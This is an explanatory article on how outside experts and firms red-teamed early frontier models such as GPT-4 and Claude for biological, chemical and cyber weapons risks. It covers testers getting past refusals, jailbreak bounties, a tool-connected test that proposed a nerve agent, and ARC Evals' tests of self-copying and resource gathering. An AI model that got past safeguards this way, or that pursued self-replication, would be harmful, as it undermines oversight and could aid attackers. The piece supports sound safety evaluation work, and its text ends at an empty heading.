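# The outside experts who tested early frontier AI models for biological and cyber risks

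## Who were the outside experts, and what were they asked to test?

Between 2022 and 2024, frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) asked outside experts to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They mainly wanted specialists in the subject being tested, such as virology or computer security, rather than in AI. The experts came from a biosecurity firm, a policy research organisation, universities and the security industry. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as well as cyberattacks, but biology soon drew most of the attention.

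### Why a chatbot raised questions about weapons

A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 first learns to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. Its developers do not choose each subject it learns, so a program that drafts birthday poems may also answer questions about growing bacteria or finding flaws in code. A similar worry arose in 1995. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) describes how US lawmakers tried to outlaw bomb recipes on the early internet, weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing.

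Unlike a web page, a chatbot answers follow-up questions. *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities* (Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, 2024) compares it to an expert laboratory assistant who tutors a beginner and might raise no moral objection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate in July 2023 that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this gap helps prevent attacks (Kasperowicz, *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, Fox News).

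Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, told Semafor that a model cannot replace hands-on laboratory experience. She was referring to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Esvelt and colleagues also treat tacit knowledge as the historical barrier. The two sides disagree about whether conversation with a model can supply some of that knowledge or help a person do without it, and in 2023 hardly anyone had tested this. Models have since become far more capable. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its models as "High capability" in biology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

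AI engineers could not judge the danger by reading the models' answers themselves, because wrong answers are as fluent as right ones. An engineer with two confident descriptions of a laboratory procedure cannot tell which would fail. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks that accompanied the model, says the company engaged experts partly for areas that "require expertise to evaluate". Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) adds that an attacker usually has to combine many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming paragraph proves little. Evaluators therefore have to know which pieces matter, and how accurate and how frequent the right answers must be before they become dangerous.

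The experts also needed the engineers' help to test the models. OpenAI found that its domain experts struggled to get useful results from the model before it was trained to follow instructions, and Anthropic's biosecurity specialists had to learn to prompt a model in ways that got past its refusals. Much of what the experts and engineers found together stayed private because true information about weapons can do harm when it spreads, which specialists call an information hazard. This is one reason the public record of who did what is so limited.

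### The vocabulary of testing

A school that fears its pupils will use a chatbot to cheat in French can illustrate the main terms. The school would begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause a given harm, what steps they would take, and which step they can't currently get past. The likely culprit is a pupil short of time, who would paste the exercise into a chatbot and hand in the result. The obstacle is a teacher who recognises clumsy machine French, and it would disappear if the machine's French improved.

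Red teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model, to learn what it can do and where its protections fail. For example, a teacher might spend an afternoon trying to get a homework program, which should only give hints, to write the whole exercise. If the teacher succeeds, the school learns that this can happen, but not how often. To find out how often, the school needs a capability evaluation, a repeatable test of what a model can do in a given subject, scored against set answers or a human baseline. The school could have the program translate a hundred fixed sentences, compare its score with the class average, and repeat the test on each new version.

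Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the internet and other existing sources alone. To measure it, researchers can give one group existing sources, give another group the same sources and a model, and compare the results. A model may do a task perfectly and still provide no uplift if a free website already does it as well. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* applies this design to biology, with 50 experts holding doctorates and 50 people at student level. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), Casagrande, the head of the biosecurity firm, told a Senate forum that red teaming like his firm's cannot show by itself whether a model serves an attacker better than a search engine or a library.

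Catastrophic-risk rules are developers' own written policies on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rules call for stronger protections. In the school example, the rule might be that coursework moves into a supervised hall once any chatbot scores above 90 on the hundred sentences. Choosing 90 over 70 as the threshold takes someone who knows how pupils cheat, and setting a threshold for weapons risks likewise takes someone who knows about weapons.

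### From GPT-4 to the end of 2024

- August 2022: GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts to probe it.
- February 2023: Gryphon Scientific begins its work with model developers, of whom Anthropic was the first to approach it, as Casagrande recounts.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, reports on its tests of GPT-4 and of Claude, Anthropic's model.
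- July 2023: at the White House, developers commit themselves to internal and external security testing, with biosecurity and cybersecurity among the risks. Five days later Anthropic describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order under which developers of the most advanced models must report safety test results to the federal government.
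- November 2023: at the Bletchley Park summit in England, eleven countries and the leading developers agree to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- January 2024: the research organisation RAND releases the results of its exercise on planning biological attacks, which it announces in RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). OpenAI publishes its study of 100 people.
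- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- July 2024: OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announce joint work on measuring uplift in biological tasks.
- August 2024: in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company reports work with more than 100 outside red-teamers and an assessment under its Preparedness Framework.
- October 2024: Anthropic releases an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British government institutes had tested together beforehand, as they describe in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

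Outside testing came before the written rules by sixteen months at OpenAI and seven months at Anthropic. The experts could therefore have shaped the rules, though the order of events does not prove that they did.

### A firm, some individuals and a few independent bodies

The outside experts included firms under contract, individuals paid by the hour, and organizations that studied models with their own or their donors' money. Accounts of these years tend not to distinguish between these groups, but the difference matters because whoever pays usually has more say in which questions to ask and what to publish.

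Gryphon Scientific is the clear example of a firm among the outside experts. Casagrande says Anthropic approached it to red-team its models and later engaged it again to map the worst misuses of biology. For that second project, Gryphon held workshops to gather the views of more than 20 biosecurity experts. He also says the firm was building evaluations with "several developers", whom he does not name. Semafor writes that Anthropic "hired" Gryphon and cites Anthropic's July 2023 account for the 150 hours. Anthropic does not name the firm in that account, but the dates fit, since Anthropic describes the previous six months and Casagrande counts from February. The commercial relationship is well supported, but the fee and terms are unknown.

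For GPT-4, OpenAI worked mostly with individuals. Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model and that most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. At that rate, each tester cost OpenAI $1,000 to $4,000, and fifty testers cost at most about $200,000, which is very little for a company of its size. In *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023), the University of Rochester describes its chemical engineer Andrew White as "a person paid by OpenAI". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) likewise confirms in its own piece, also titled *OpenAI's red team*, that Heather Frase took part. Both universities employed people who worked for OpenAI, but neither source shows that the university itself did.

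OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 and thanks 41 of them by name, without giving their employers. Murgia gives affiliations for 14. White is the only chemist among those 14, and none is a biosecurity specialist. It is unclear from these two sources who judged GPT-4's answers on biology. OpenAI also writes that it "contracted external cybersecurity experts" but does not link any name to that work, so they may have been a firm or several freelancers.

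RAND paid for its study with gifts from its supporters and income from its operations, according to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Unnamed AI laboratories supplied secure access to two models, which appear only as "LLM A" and "LLM B". Of the 45 people who played attackers, 27 came from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, whose staff also helped to design the exercise. Gryphon therefore worked in the same year as a developer's contractor and as a partner in this study, which no developer funded. How RAND compensated Gryphon is unknown.

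ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR, took no fee. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its evaluations back to March 2023 and states that it accepts no compensation for them, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR says it is funded by donations, and in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it describes the early work as informal pilots. ARC Evals also studied a different risk from the weapons specialists. The interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* shows that Beth Barnes, who led the team, was asking whether a model might seize power on its own. For GPT-4, this meant testing whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. ARC Evals is often mentioned alongside the weapons specialists because OpenAI counted its work as part of the same red teaming.

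SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the hardest to link to a particular developer. Kevin Esvelt, an associate professor who runs an affiliated research group at MIT, signed its February 2024 letter to the US standards agency NIST. Esvelt and colleagues mention no contract with any developer. SecureBio states in *AI and Biotechnology Risks* that it works with "model developers", without naming them. It has since reported that all the leading developers cite its tests in their model documentation or risk frameworks, but a company can cite a published test without having paid for it. Any paid work for a particular developer before the end of 2024 can therefore only be presumed.

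| Outsider | What it was | Developer | Subject | Relation | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity firm | Anthropic; several others, unnamed | Biology: red teaming, misuse scenarios, evaluations | Firm under contract; fee and terms unknown | Casagrande; Semafor |
| RAND | Non-profit policy research organisation | Unnamed laboratories gave access | Planning a biological attack, with and without a model | Own income and gifts | Mouton and colleagues |
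| SecureBio and Kevin Esvelt | Non-profit with an affiliated MIT group | Unknown | Biology evaluations | Unknown | Esvelt and colleagues; SecureBio |
| Individual GPT-4 testers | More than 50 academics and professionals | OpenAI | Many, including chemistry, biology and nuclear risks | Mostly hourly pay, on the evidence of those interviewed | OpenAI; Murgia |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Non-profit team of AI researchers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Whether a model could copy itself and gather resources | No fee; access and free use of models | METR; OpenAI |
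| Cyber specialists | Unnamed | OpenAI | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Contract; firm or individuals unknown | OpenAI |

### Whose knowledge was it?

One question is whether the developers had their own knowledge of how attacks happen or relied on experts they hired. Anthropic calls its work with domain experts "the most important starting point", but Mouton and colleagues write that much of the specialised knowledge for assessing AI threats lies inside the companies. Both can be right, since the companies understood the models and the outside experts understood the weapons. Developers can also make the experts' knowledge their own. Anthropic wanted to turn its experts' judgement into automated tests, which a developer can run without calling the experts back.

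The other question is whether governments could have obtained the same knowledge instead. The Stack reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued in autumn 2023 that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". Mouton and colleagues used no classified information and required no security clearances, so a government could have commissioned a similar exercise from the same people if developers had given it access to their models. Governments later obtained some of that access. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and its testers included threat specialists it had chosen itself. But no such institute existed in August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting, so the answer for that period depends on whether another part of government could have hired these specialists and gained access to the models.

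## What did OpenAI's outside testers do before the release of GPT-4?

OpenAI left the outsiders it recruited from August 2022 largely free to decide how to test GPT-4. According to its system card, staff first guessed which areas carried the highest risk, experts tested those areas, and the company adjusted its plan and added protections between rounds. Staff based their guesses partly on harms that earlier language models had shown and partly on subjects in which users were taking more interest. These guesses led OpenAI to seek experts in 13 fields, including chemistry, biorisk, nuclear risks and cybersecurity, as well as fairness, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. The weapons testers were therefore probably a minority, working alongside people who checked the model for prejudice and invented facts.

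Accounts differ on how many people took part. OpenAI gives a figure of more than 50. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a set of case studies from an industry association, puts the number of recruits at 41, which is also how many people OpenAI thanks by name. Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), remembers about 30, only half of them active. Labenz, who co-founded a video startup, first received GPT-4 as a customer and then asked to join the safety review. OpenAI removed him in autumn 2022 for discussing the model with people outside the company, so his count may be lower partly because others were recruited after he left. OpenAI's figure may also include specialists who did not want to be named.

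### Where the testers worked

A count by type of employer has to rest on the 14 testers whose affiliations Murgia lists.

| Type of employer | Number | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 8 | Hendrycks, Hernández-Orallo, Kingsley, Mills, Röttger, Sap, White, Zhou |
| Policy research bodies, including centres at universities | 3 | Frase, Kahn, Ovadya |
| Companies | 2 | Gollo, Labenz |
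| Other non-profits | 1 | Pakzad |

Only three of the 14 clearly worked on weapons, attacks or crime. Andrew White, the Rochester chemical engineer, tested GPT-4 on chemistry. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, looked at how it might help in a cyberattack on military systems, and Heather Frase of Georgetown's CSET tested whether it could help criminals. None of the 14 appears as an independent consultant or a government employee. The sample is limited because it leaves out the cybersecurity specialists under contract and whoever handled biology.

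OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of testers shaped the results. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thinks its recruiting gave priority to risks that already worried academics and AI firms. An export control officer or a public health inspector might have asked different questions about weapons.

A second group of specialists got access to GPT-4 through Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Microsoft learned of the model in October 2022 and had more than 20 of its own staff probe it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft also gave access to a small group of national security experts and interviewed them about the risks. The experts' names and findings remain private.

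### Why domain experts struggled with the base model

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. If asked about a laboratory procedure, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. People who work with base models learn to write prompts that make a good answer the most likely continuation. A virologist has no reason to know this technique, and may wrongly conclude from a rambling reply that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

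OpenAI therefore concentrated on two later versions. It had tuned "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions, with few safety measures, and "GPT-4-launch" to be helpful and harmless. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for testing tuned models: a model without this later training generally does not show everything it can do. GPT-4-early was close to an unrestricted model, meaning one that testers use without its usual refusals, filters or monitoring. Labenz recalls that it tried to satisfy any request, however vile.

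Skill at prompting mattered even with the tuned version. Labenz writes that most testers had little of it, and that they underrated GPT-4 because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. OpenAI later told NIST that thorough evaluation requires AI experts who can draw out a model's abilities. The testers' negative findings are therefore weaker evidence than their positive ones, since a useless answer may only reflect a bad prompt.

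### What they found about chemical and biological weapons

The weapons testing covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI assumed that, besides information, a weapon-maker needs materials and equipment that export controls and licences make hard to get. Its testers looked at whether GPT-4 made the information easier to get.

The testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to quickly gather public but hard-to-find facts and explain them to a non-expert. The company expected individuals and groups without scientific training to gain the most.

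The results on biology and chemistry were mixed. The model could give some information about what makes pathogens more or less harmful, propose changes to known compounds, and comment usefully on a user's plans for acquiring what a weapon would need. But many answers were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could delay an attacker or make the attempt fail. Long answers were more likely to contain errors, and answers to requests for multi-step instructions were especially likely to be vague or inaccurate.

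### Andrew White's chemistry test

White had been using early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester. He told Murgia that he had connected the model to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and used it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. The model also found a company that could make the compound.

The system card describes a harmless version of such a test. OpenAI does not name the tester, but the description fits White's test. The tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the literature, looking up molecules, proposing modifications and checking whether a supplier sold the resulting compounds. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model used each tool in turn and found alternatives that were for sale. OpenAI warns that the same procedure could work for dangerous compounds. The tester also ordered one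 of the proposed chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not establish whether the supplier had relied on the buyer's academic status or made an error.

White's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the card that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The tools may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have meant more by "engineer" than suggesting a structure. Neither source reports that anyone checked whether White's compound would have worked. Still, his test gave OpenAI good reason to examine the model with the tools that users would attach to it, because testing it only in a chat window would have missed part of the risk.

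After testing GPT-4, White co-authored a paper on ChemCrow, a system that connects a language model to chemistry tools for tasks such as drug discovery (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023). Rose-Hulman, the college where White studied, reports that his testing led to meetings with the White House, the National Security Council and foreign governments. Ahmad and colleagues list early access as a general problem of red teaming because it can give testers an advantage in their own research.

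### From findings to refusals

OpenAI used the testers' work partly to change what the released model would answer. In one training step, a copy of GPT-4 graded the model's responses against a written rubric, sorting them into types such as proper refusals, evasive refusals, harmful answers and safe answers. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing requests that the company knew to be harmful, and for answering harmless ones so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

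OpenAI took most of the prompts for this training from ordinary users' conversations and added some from the red-teamers, along with synthetic and public ones. It is unknown how many of the added prompts concerned weapons. The card illustrates the intended effect with a request about making a dangerous chemical at home, which GPT-4-early answered and GPT-4-launch declined.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The figure covers all such content, from hate speech to illicit advice, so it doesn't measure how well the refusals worked for biology. Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer during the months of testing. Labenz was less impressed because a late version that OpenAI had trained to refuse unsafe requests still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

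Refusal training also left the model's underlying knowledge in place. OpenAI reports reducing erotic text in GPT-4's training data and removing personal information where feasible, but mentions no filtering of weapons information. It warns that the model still has latent harmful abilities and that users can sometimes get around the refusals. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI says it filtered CBRN material, among other content, out of the training data.

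### What the testing cost

If fifty testers each worked 10 to 40 hours at $100 an hour, OpenAI would have paid $50,000 to $200,000 for 500 to 2,000 hours of work. That is at most about as many hours as one full-time employee works in a year.

This estimate assumes that OpenAI paid every tester the rate most of Murgia's interviewees reported, and that nobody worked outside the reported range of hours. With 41 testers, the range falls to $41,000 to $164,000. Labenz fits neither assumption, since he took no money and says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, or roughly 700 hours. At the usual rate, his time would have cost about $70,000, more than the low estimate for the whole group.

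The estimate also leaves out the OpenAI staff who ran the exercise and retrained the model, computing, any separate fee for the cybersecurity specialists, and the unpaid work of ARC Evals. Ahmad and colleagues say this kind of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and warn that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. The testers' fees were probably a small part of the real cost. The fees were low because universities and think tanks had already paid for most of the expertise.

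### Why the results were hard to measure

If the 500 to 2,000 hours were split evenly, each of the 13 fields would have received roughly 40 to 150 hours. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours on biology alone in 2023. OpenAI may have given weapons more than an even share, but no tester whose hours fell within Murgia's range had more than a working week to learn an unfamiliar system and search it for dangers.

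They also worked with little guidance, and Labenz complains of scant direction, coaching and feedback. Ahmad and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, defend open-ended instructions as a way to discover new risks, especially where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows what a good one would measure. That is a fair defence for 2022, when no one had tested a model this capable for weapons risks. But free exploration cannot show how often a problem occurs. One tester may get an answer after one try and another after 30, and both will report that the model can answer the question. OpenAI describes the examples in its system card as cherry-picked.

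The comparison with search engines was the closest the exercise came to measuring uplift, but it was too informal to establish much. OpenAI doesn't report how many questions or testers were involved, or the average time saved, and no separate group worked with search engines alone. The testers also chose the questions themselves. Specialists can spot a wrong answer and move on, which a beginner can't do, so the time they saved may not apply to the untrained users whom OpenAI expected to benefit most. OpenAI later ran a controlled study of biological tasks to address this problem.

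OpenAI built automatic tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice to compare successive versions of the model, but it describes none for biological or chemical weapons. The outside experts worked on early versions of the model and on precursors of the launch version. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before release.

Aviv Ovadya, a tester from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in a Marketplace interview, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, that this kind of testing had to go further. Frase told Murgia that systems behave differently once people are using them, and proposed a public register of incidents.

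### From one exercise to a standing network

In September 2023 OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it could call on at any stage of development instead of recruiting before each major release. OpenAI promised to pay members for each project and asked for as little as five hours a year. Members would usually have to sign non-disclosure agreements, but they did not need experience with AI. The company named 26 fields, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It left out biorisk and nuclear risks, which were both on the GPT-4 list, but said the 26 fields were not a complete list.

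OpenAI's description of the people who tested GPT-4o lists the same 26 fields in the same order, which suggests that many of the testers came from the network. More than 100 people took part between March and June 2024. They spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, a clear response to the narrow recruiting of 2022. They worked in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people, so some must have taken part more than once. At least one, Ciel Qi, had also tested GPT-4.

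The testing of GPT-4o focused on new risks from its ability to listen and speak, not on weapons. It showed that the model occasionally imitated the user's own voice. OpenAI responded with a program that detects and blocks unapproved voices, and measured how well it worked. The testers also covered the natural sciences, but OpenAI reports no added risk from text and images beyond what it had described for earlier models. The group was larger than before and came from a wider range of places, but there is no sign that it had more expertise in weapons.

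The method later became more systematic. Ahmad and colleagues write that by November 2024, OpenAI usually asked testers to record their findings in a set format, which could include the prompt and answer, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Staff could then turn these records into automatic tests. Scientists also helped evaluate how well the o1 models, a newer family built for reasoning, could develop protocols for biological experiments.

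According to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, the company was still using the network in December 2024, alongside specialist testing organisations and the American and British government institutes. In November 2025, OpenAI divided its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and direct probing by subject experts. The GPT-4 exercise was mostly expert probing, though ARC Evals also carried out an early independent evaluation.

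By July 2026, OpenAI was also offering prizes through a private programme. It pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a predefined set of biosafety protections in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). One prize equals a quarter of the highest estimate of the GPT-4 testers' total fees. Unlike the 2022 exercise, the programme has a fixed measure of success, but it tests how strong the protections are, not how much the model's knowledge would help an attacker.

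## How did Gryphon Scientific test Claude's knowledge of biological weapons?

Gryphon Scientific spent more than 150 hours with Claude, repeatedly asking it a fixed list of questions, whereas OpenAI's testers had explored GPT-4 freely. Anthropic described the project in July 2023, and Casagrande told US senators more about it that December. Both shared the method and some general conclusions but withheld the questions and answers.

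### The people and the model

Gryphon, founded in 2005, was a small consulting company that worked on health, safety and security. Casagrande, a biochemist, had been a United Nations weapons inspector. The staff he assigned to the project had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. The firm also had some experience with language models. *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023), a slide presentation by Gryphon's chief scientific officer, describes the firm's work for a US government health institute, building a tool that used such models to explain vaccine misinformation.

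Anthropic and its experts began in February 2023 with a threat model, then probed Claude through a secure interface that Anthropic had built for the purpose. The interface lacked the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools, but Claude was still only partly unrestricted. The experts had to get past its refusals, and a refusal or an evasive answer could have hidden relevant knowledge. By May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card for its Claude 4 models, it was giving testers versions with the harmlessness safeguards removed.

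### The questions

Gryphon wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about the points where someone without specialist knowledge would get stuck. The questions covered seven subjects: choosing a biological agent, acquiring it, growing it, preparing it for release, fitting it to a munition, picking a target and time, and achieving the intended effect.

Few scientists know that whole path. Casagrande reports that Claude could help an experienced scientist with the later subjects, in which biologists have no formal training, and could help people with less training on the earlier ones. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said in the 2026 New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* that experienced actors often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. An ordinary virologist could have written questions about growing viruses, but the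 questions on weaponization required people with Casagrande's unusual background.

The experts had 150 hours, which was generous by the standards of 2022. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60 questions, ten tries at each would produce 360 to 600 answers, leaving 15 to 25 minutes per answer. However, the experts also needed some of those hours to learn how to prompt the model and to help turn their judgement into tests.

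### Why Gryphon repeated each question

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Gryphon therefore asked each question at least ten times. Repetition lets testers distinguish whether the model can produce the right answer at all from how often it does.

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 30% of the time. If it tries ten times, the chance that every answer is wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 97%. Now suppose a task has seven steps, and the model has the same 30% success rate at each. The chance of getting all seven right on the first try is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02% (one in 4,600).

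| Chance that any one answer is right | At least one right answer in ten tries | Seven steps all right at the first try |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.00001% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 2.8% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 48% |

The 97% shows that the knowledge is in the model, but not that a user could get at it, because the right answer arrives among about seven wrong ones that look just as good. The ten-try figure applies to an expert who could recognise the right answer, and who therefore needs the model least. With ten tries at each step, that expert would have an 82% chance of seeing a correct answer to all seven. A beginner who picked one answer at random for each step would be back to a 0.02% chance of getting all seven right.

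The 0.02% is not the probability of a successful attack, because it assumes that mistakes at different steps are unrelated and that the user never checks anything. A real user might ask the same question ten times and take the most common answer, which works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Some mistakes would also show up in the laboratory, after the user had wasted time and materials. But a plan can fail even when every written answer is correct, because the person carrying it out lacks the skill.

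Anthropic later ran into the same problem in its own tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on SecureBio's questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 tries at each question, the score rose to 0.81. The company considered the average more realistic, because an attacker could not verify which answers were right.

### What Gryphon found

Claude answered almost all of the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. Casagrande also says that it often made mistakes and sometimes invented answers. Anthropic's summary is a little more cautious, saying that the model could produce expert-level knowledge infrequently in most areas and frequently in others. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told the Senate that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely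 and unreliably".

These statements are consistent. A model that is right one time in ten will usually be right "at least sometimes" over ten tries, so the finding about almost all questions is weaker than it sounds. The finding about the critical questions matters more, because a beginner who can't check an answer can still use one that is nearly always right. Even then, one unreliable step makes the whole process unreliable. If a model were right 95% of the time on each of six steps and 10% of the time on a seventh, it would get all seven right on the first try only 7% of the time.

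A member of Gryphon's team who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic judged that the model could help with common problems in that work as well as a postdoctoral scientist could. This bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge, because people usually learn from colleagues in the lab how to work out why an experiment has failed. But this was one person's opinion about one virus, and a user who gets troubleshooting advice by text still has to do the work by hand.

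Gryphon published no scores, and it isn't known whether a second person graded the answers independently. A second grader matters because experts do not always grade alike. Anthropic warned in 2025 that human grading had made the results of a similar set of weapons questions unreliable.

Anthropic's conclusions went further than Gryphon's rubric allowed. Anthropic concluded that a model without protections could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks the attacker could not otherwise do. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fast. But the same post lists a comparison with a search engine among the experiments still to be done, so in July 2023 the claim of uplift rested mainly on the experts' judgement. RAND's exercise was an early attempt to measure uplift.

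### The comparison with earlier models

Gryphon and the developers also tested versions of the models that simulated those from several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. Casagrande does not say whether that means 10,000 times each or in total, or how the developers simulated the older models. The developers may have used smaller models, since Anthropic mentions that its models became more capable as they got larger.

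Either way, people could hardly have marked the results by hand. At one minute per answer, even 10,000 answers would take 167 hours, more than the 150 hours Anthropic reports as the minimum for the whole project. Software probably did most of the marking, which fits Anthropic's statement that it developed quantitative evaluations with the experts.

The larger number of tries made the comparison possible. If a model gets three out of ten tries right, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, so ten tries can't reliably show that one version is better than another. With 10,000 tries per question, the margin of error shrinks to about one percentage point. If the 10,000 tries were split among a dozen questions, the margin for each question would be about three points.

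The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the next generation, which might arrive as early as 2024, would make fewer mistakes and invent less. He thought a study in 2022 would probably have found little risk, and that models able to give real help might be available by 2024. Anthropic and Amodei put the danger two to three years away. As the table above shows, even a moderate improvement would matter, because doubling the success rate at each step from 30% to 60% raises the chance of getting seven steps right 128-fold.

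Amodei supported his forecast by pointing to growth in what goes into a model. He estimated that the number of chips used in training was rising two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year, but they don't show how many more questions about weapons a model will answer correctly. Gryphon's comparison linked model progress to correct answers, but it covered only a few versions over about a year, and such a short trend can level off. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raised a different doubt, telling Semafor that people tend to project new technologies forward in a straight line and forget the difficulties of those who must use them.

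### How the forecast turned out

Tests of the next generation, Claude 3, released in March 2024, did not confirm the earlier date. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that people using Claude 3 without safeguards answered harmful biological questions slightly more accurately, and faster, than people with internet search only. Anthropic had decided in advance to call in experts if accuracy rose by more than 25%, but the gain was smaller. The largest Claude 3 model did worse than its predecessor, Claude 2.1, on some tests of biological design, so Anthropic suspected that its testing had missed some of what the model could do. Anthropic's expert consultants agreed that the model had not reached the company's warning levels.

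Claude improved quickly but unevenly over the following year. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), it went from below to comfortably above the level of expert virologists on a SecureBio test of laboratory troubleshooting, the ability that had impressed Gryphon's virologist in 2023. Its knowledge of biological weapons showed no such jump. On 33 questions about these weapons, written for Anthropic by biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then Claude 3.7 Sonnet each beat the experts on 18, and Claude Opus 4 on 17.

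Anthropic also asked groups of eight to ten people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In the trial it reported in May 2025, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. But every participant made at least one critical error, so the model improved performance on the average step much more than the chance of completing every step.

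After that trial and other tests, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution, 22 months after Amodei's testimony. In 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It had already concluded that an earlier version, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

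The forecast of two to three years therefore held up much better than the suggestion that 2024 might be enough. But Amodei had warned of a substantial risk that models would fill in "all the missing pieces", a stronger claim than meaningful help, and Anthropic was judging its own prediction. There was also little direct evidence from laboratories for a long time. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but all eight did surprisingly well, which also gave some support to critics of the tacit-knowledge argument.

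### Which misuses to prevent

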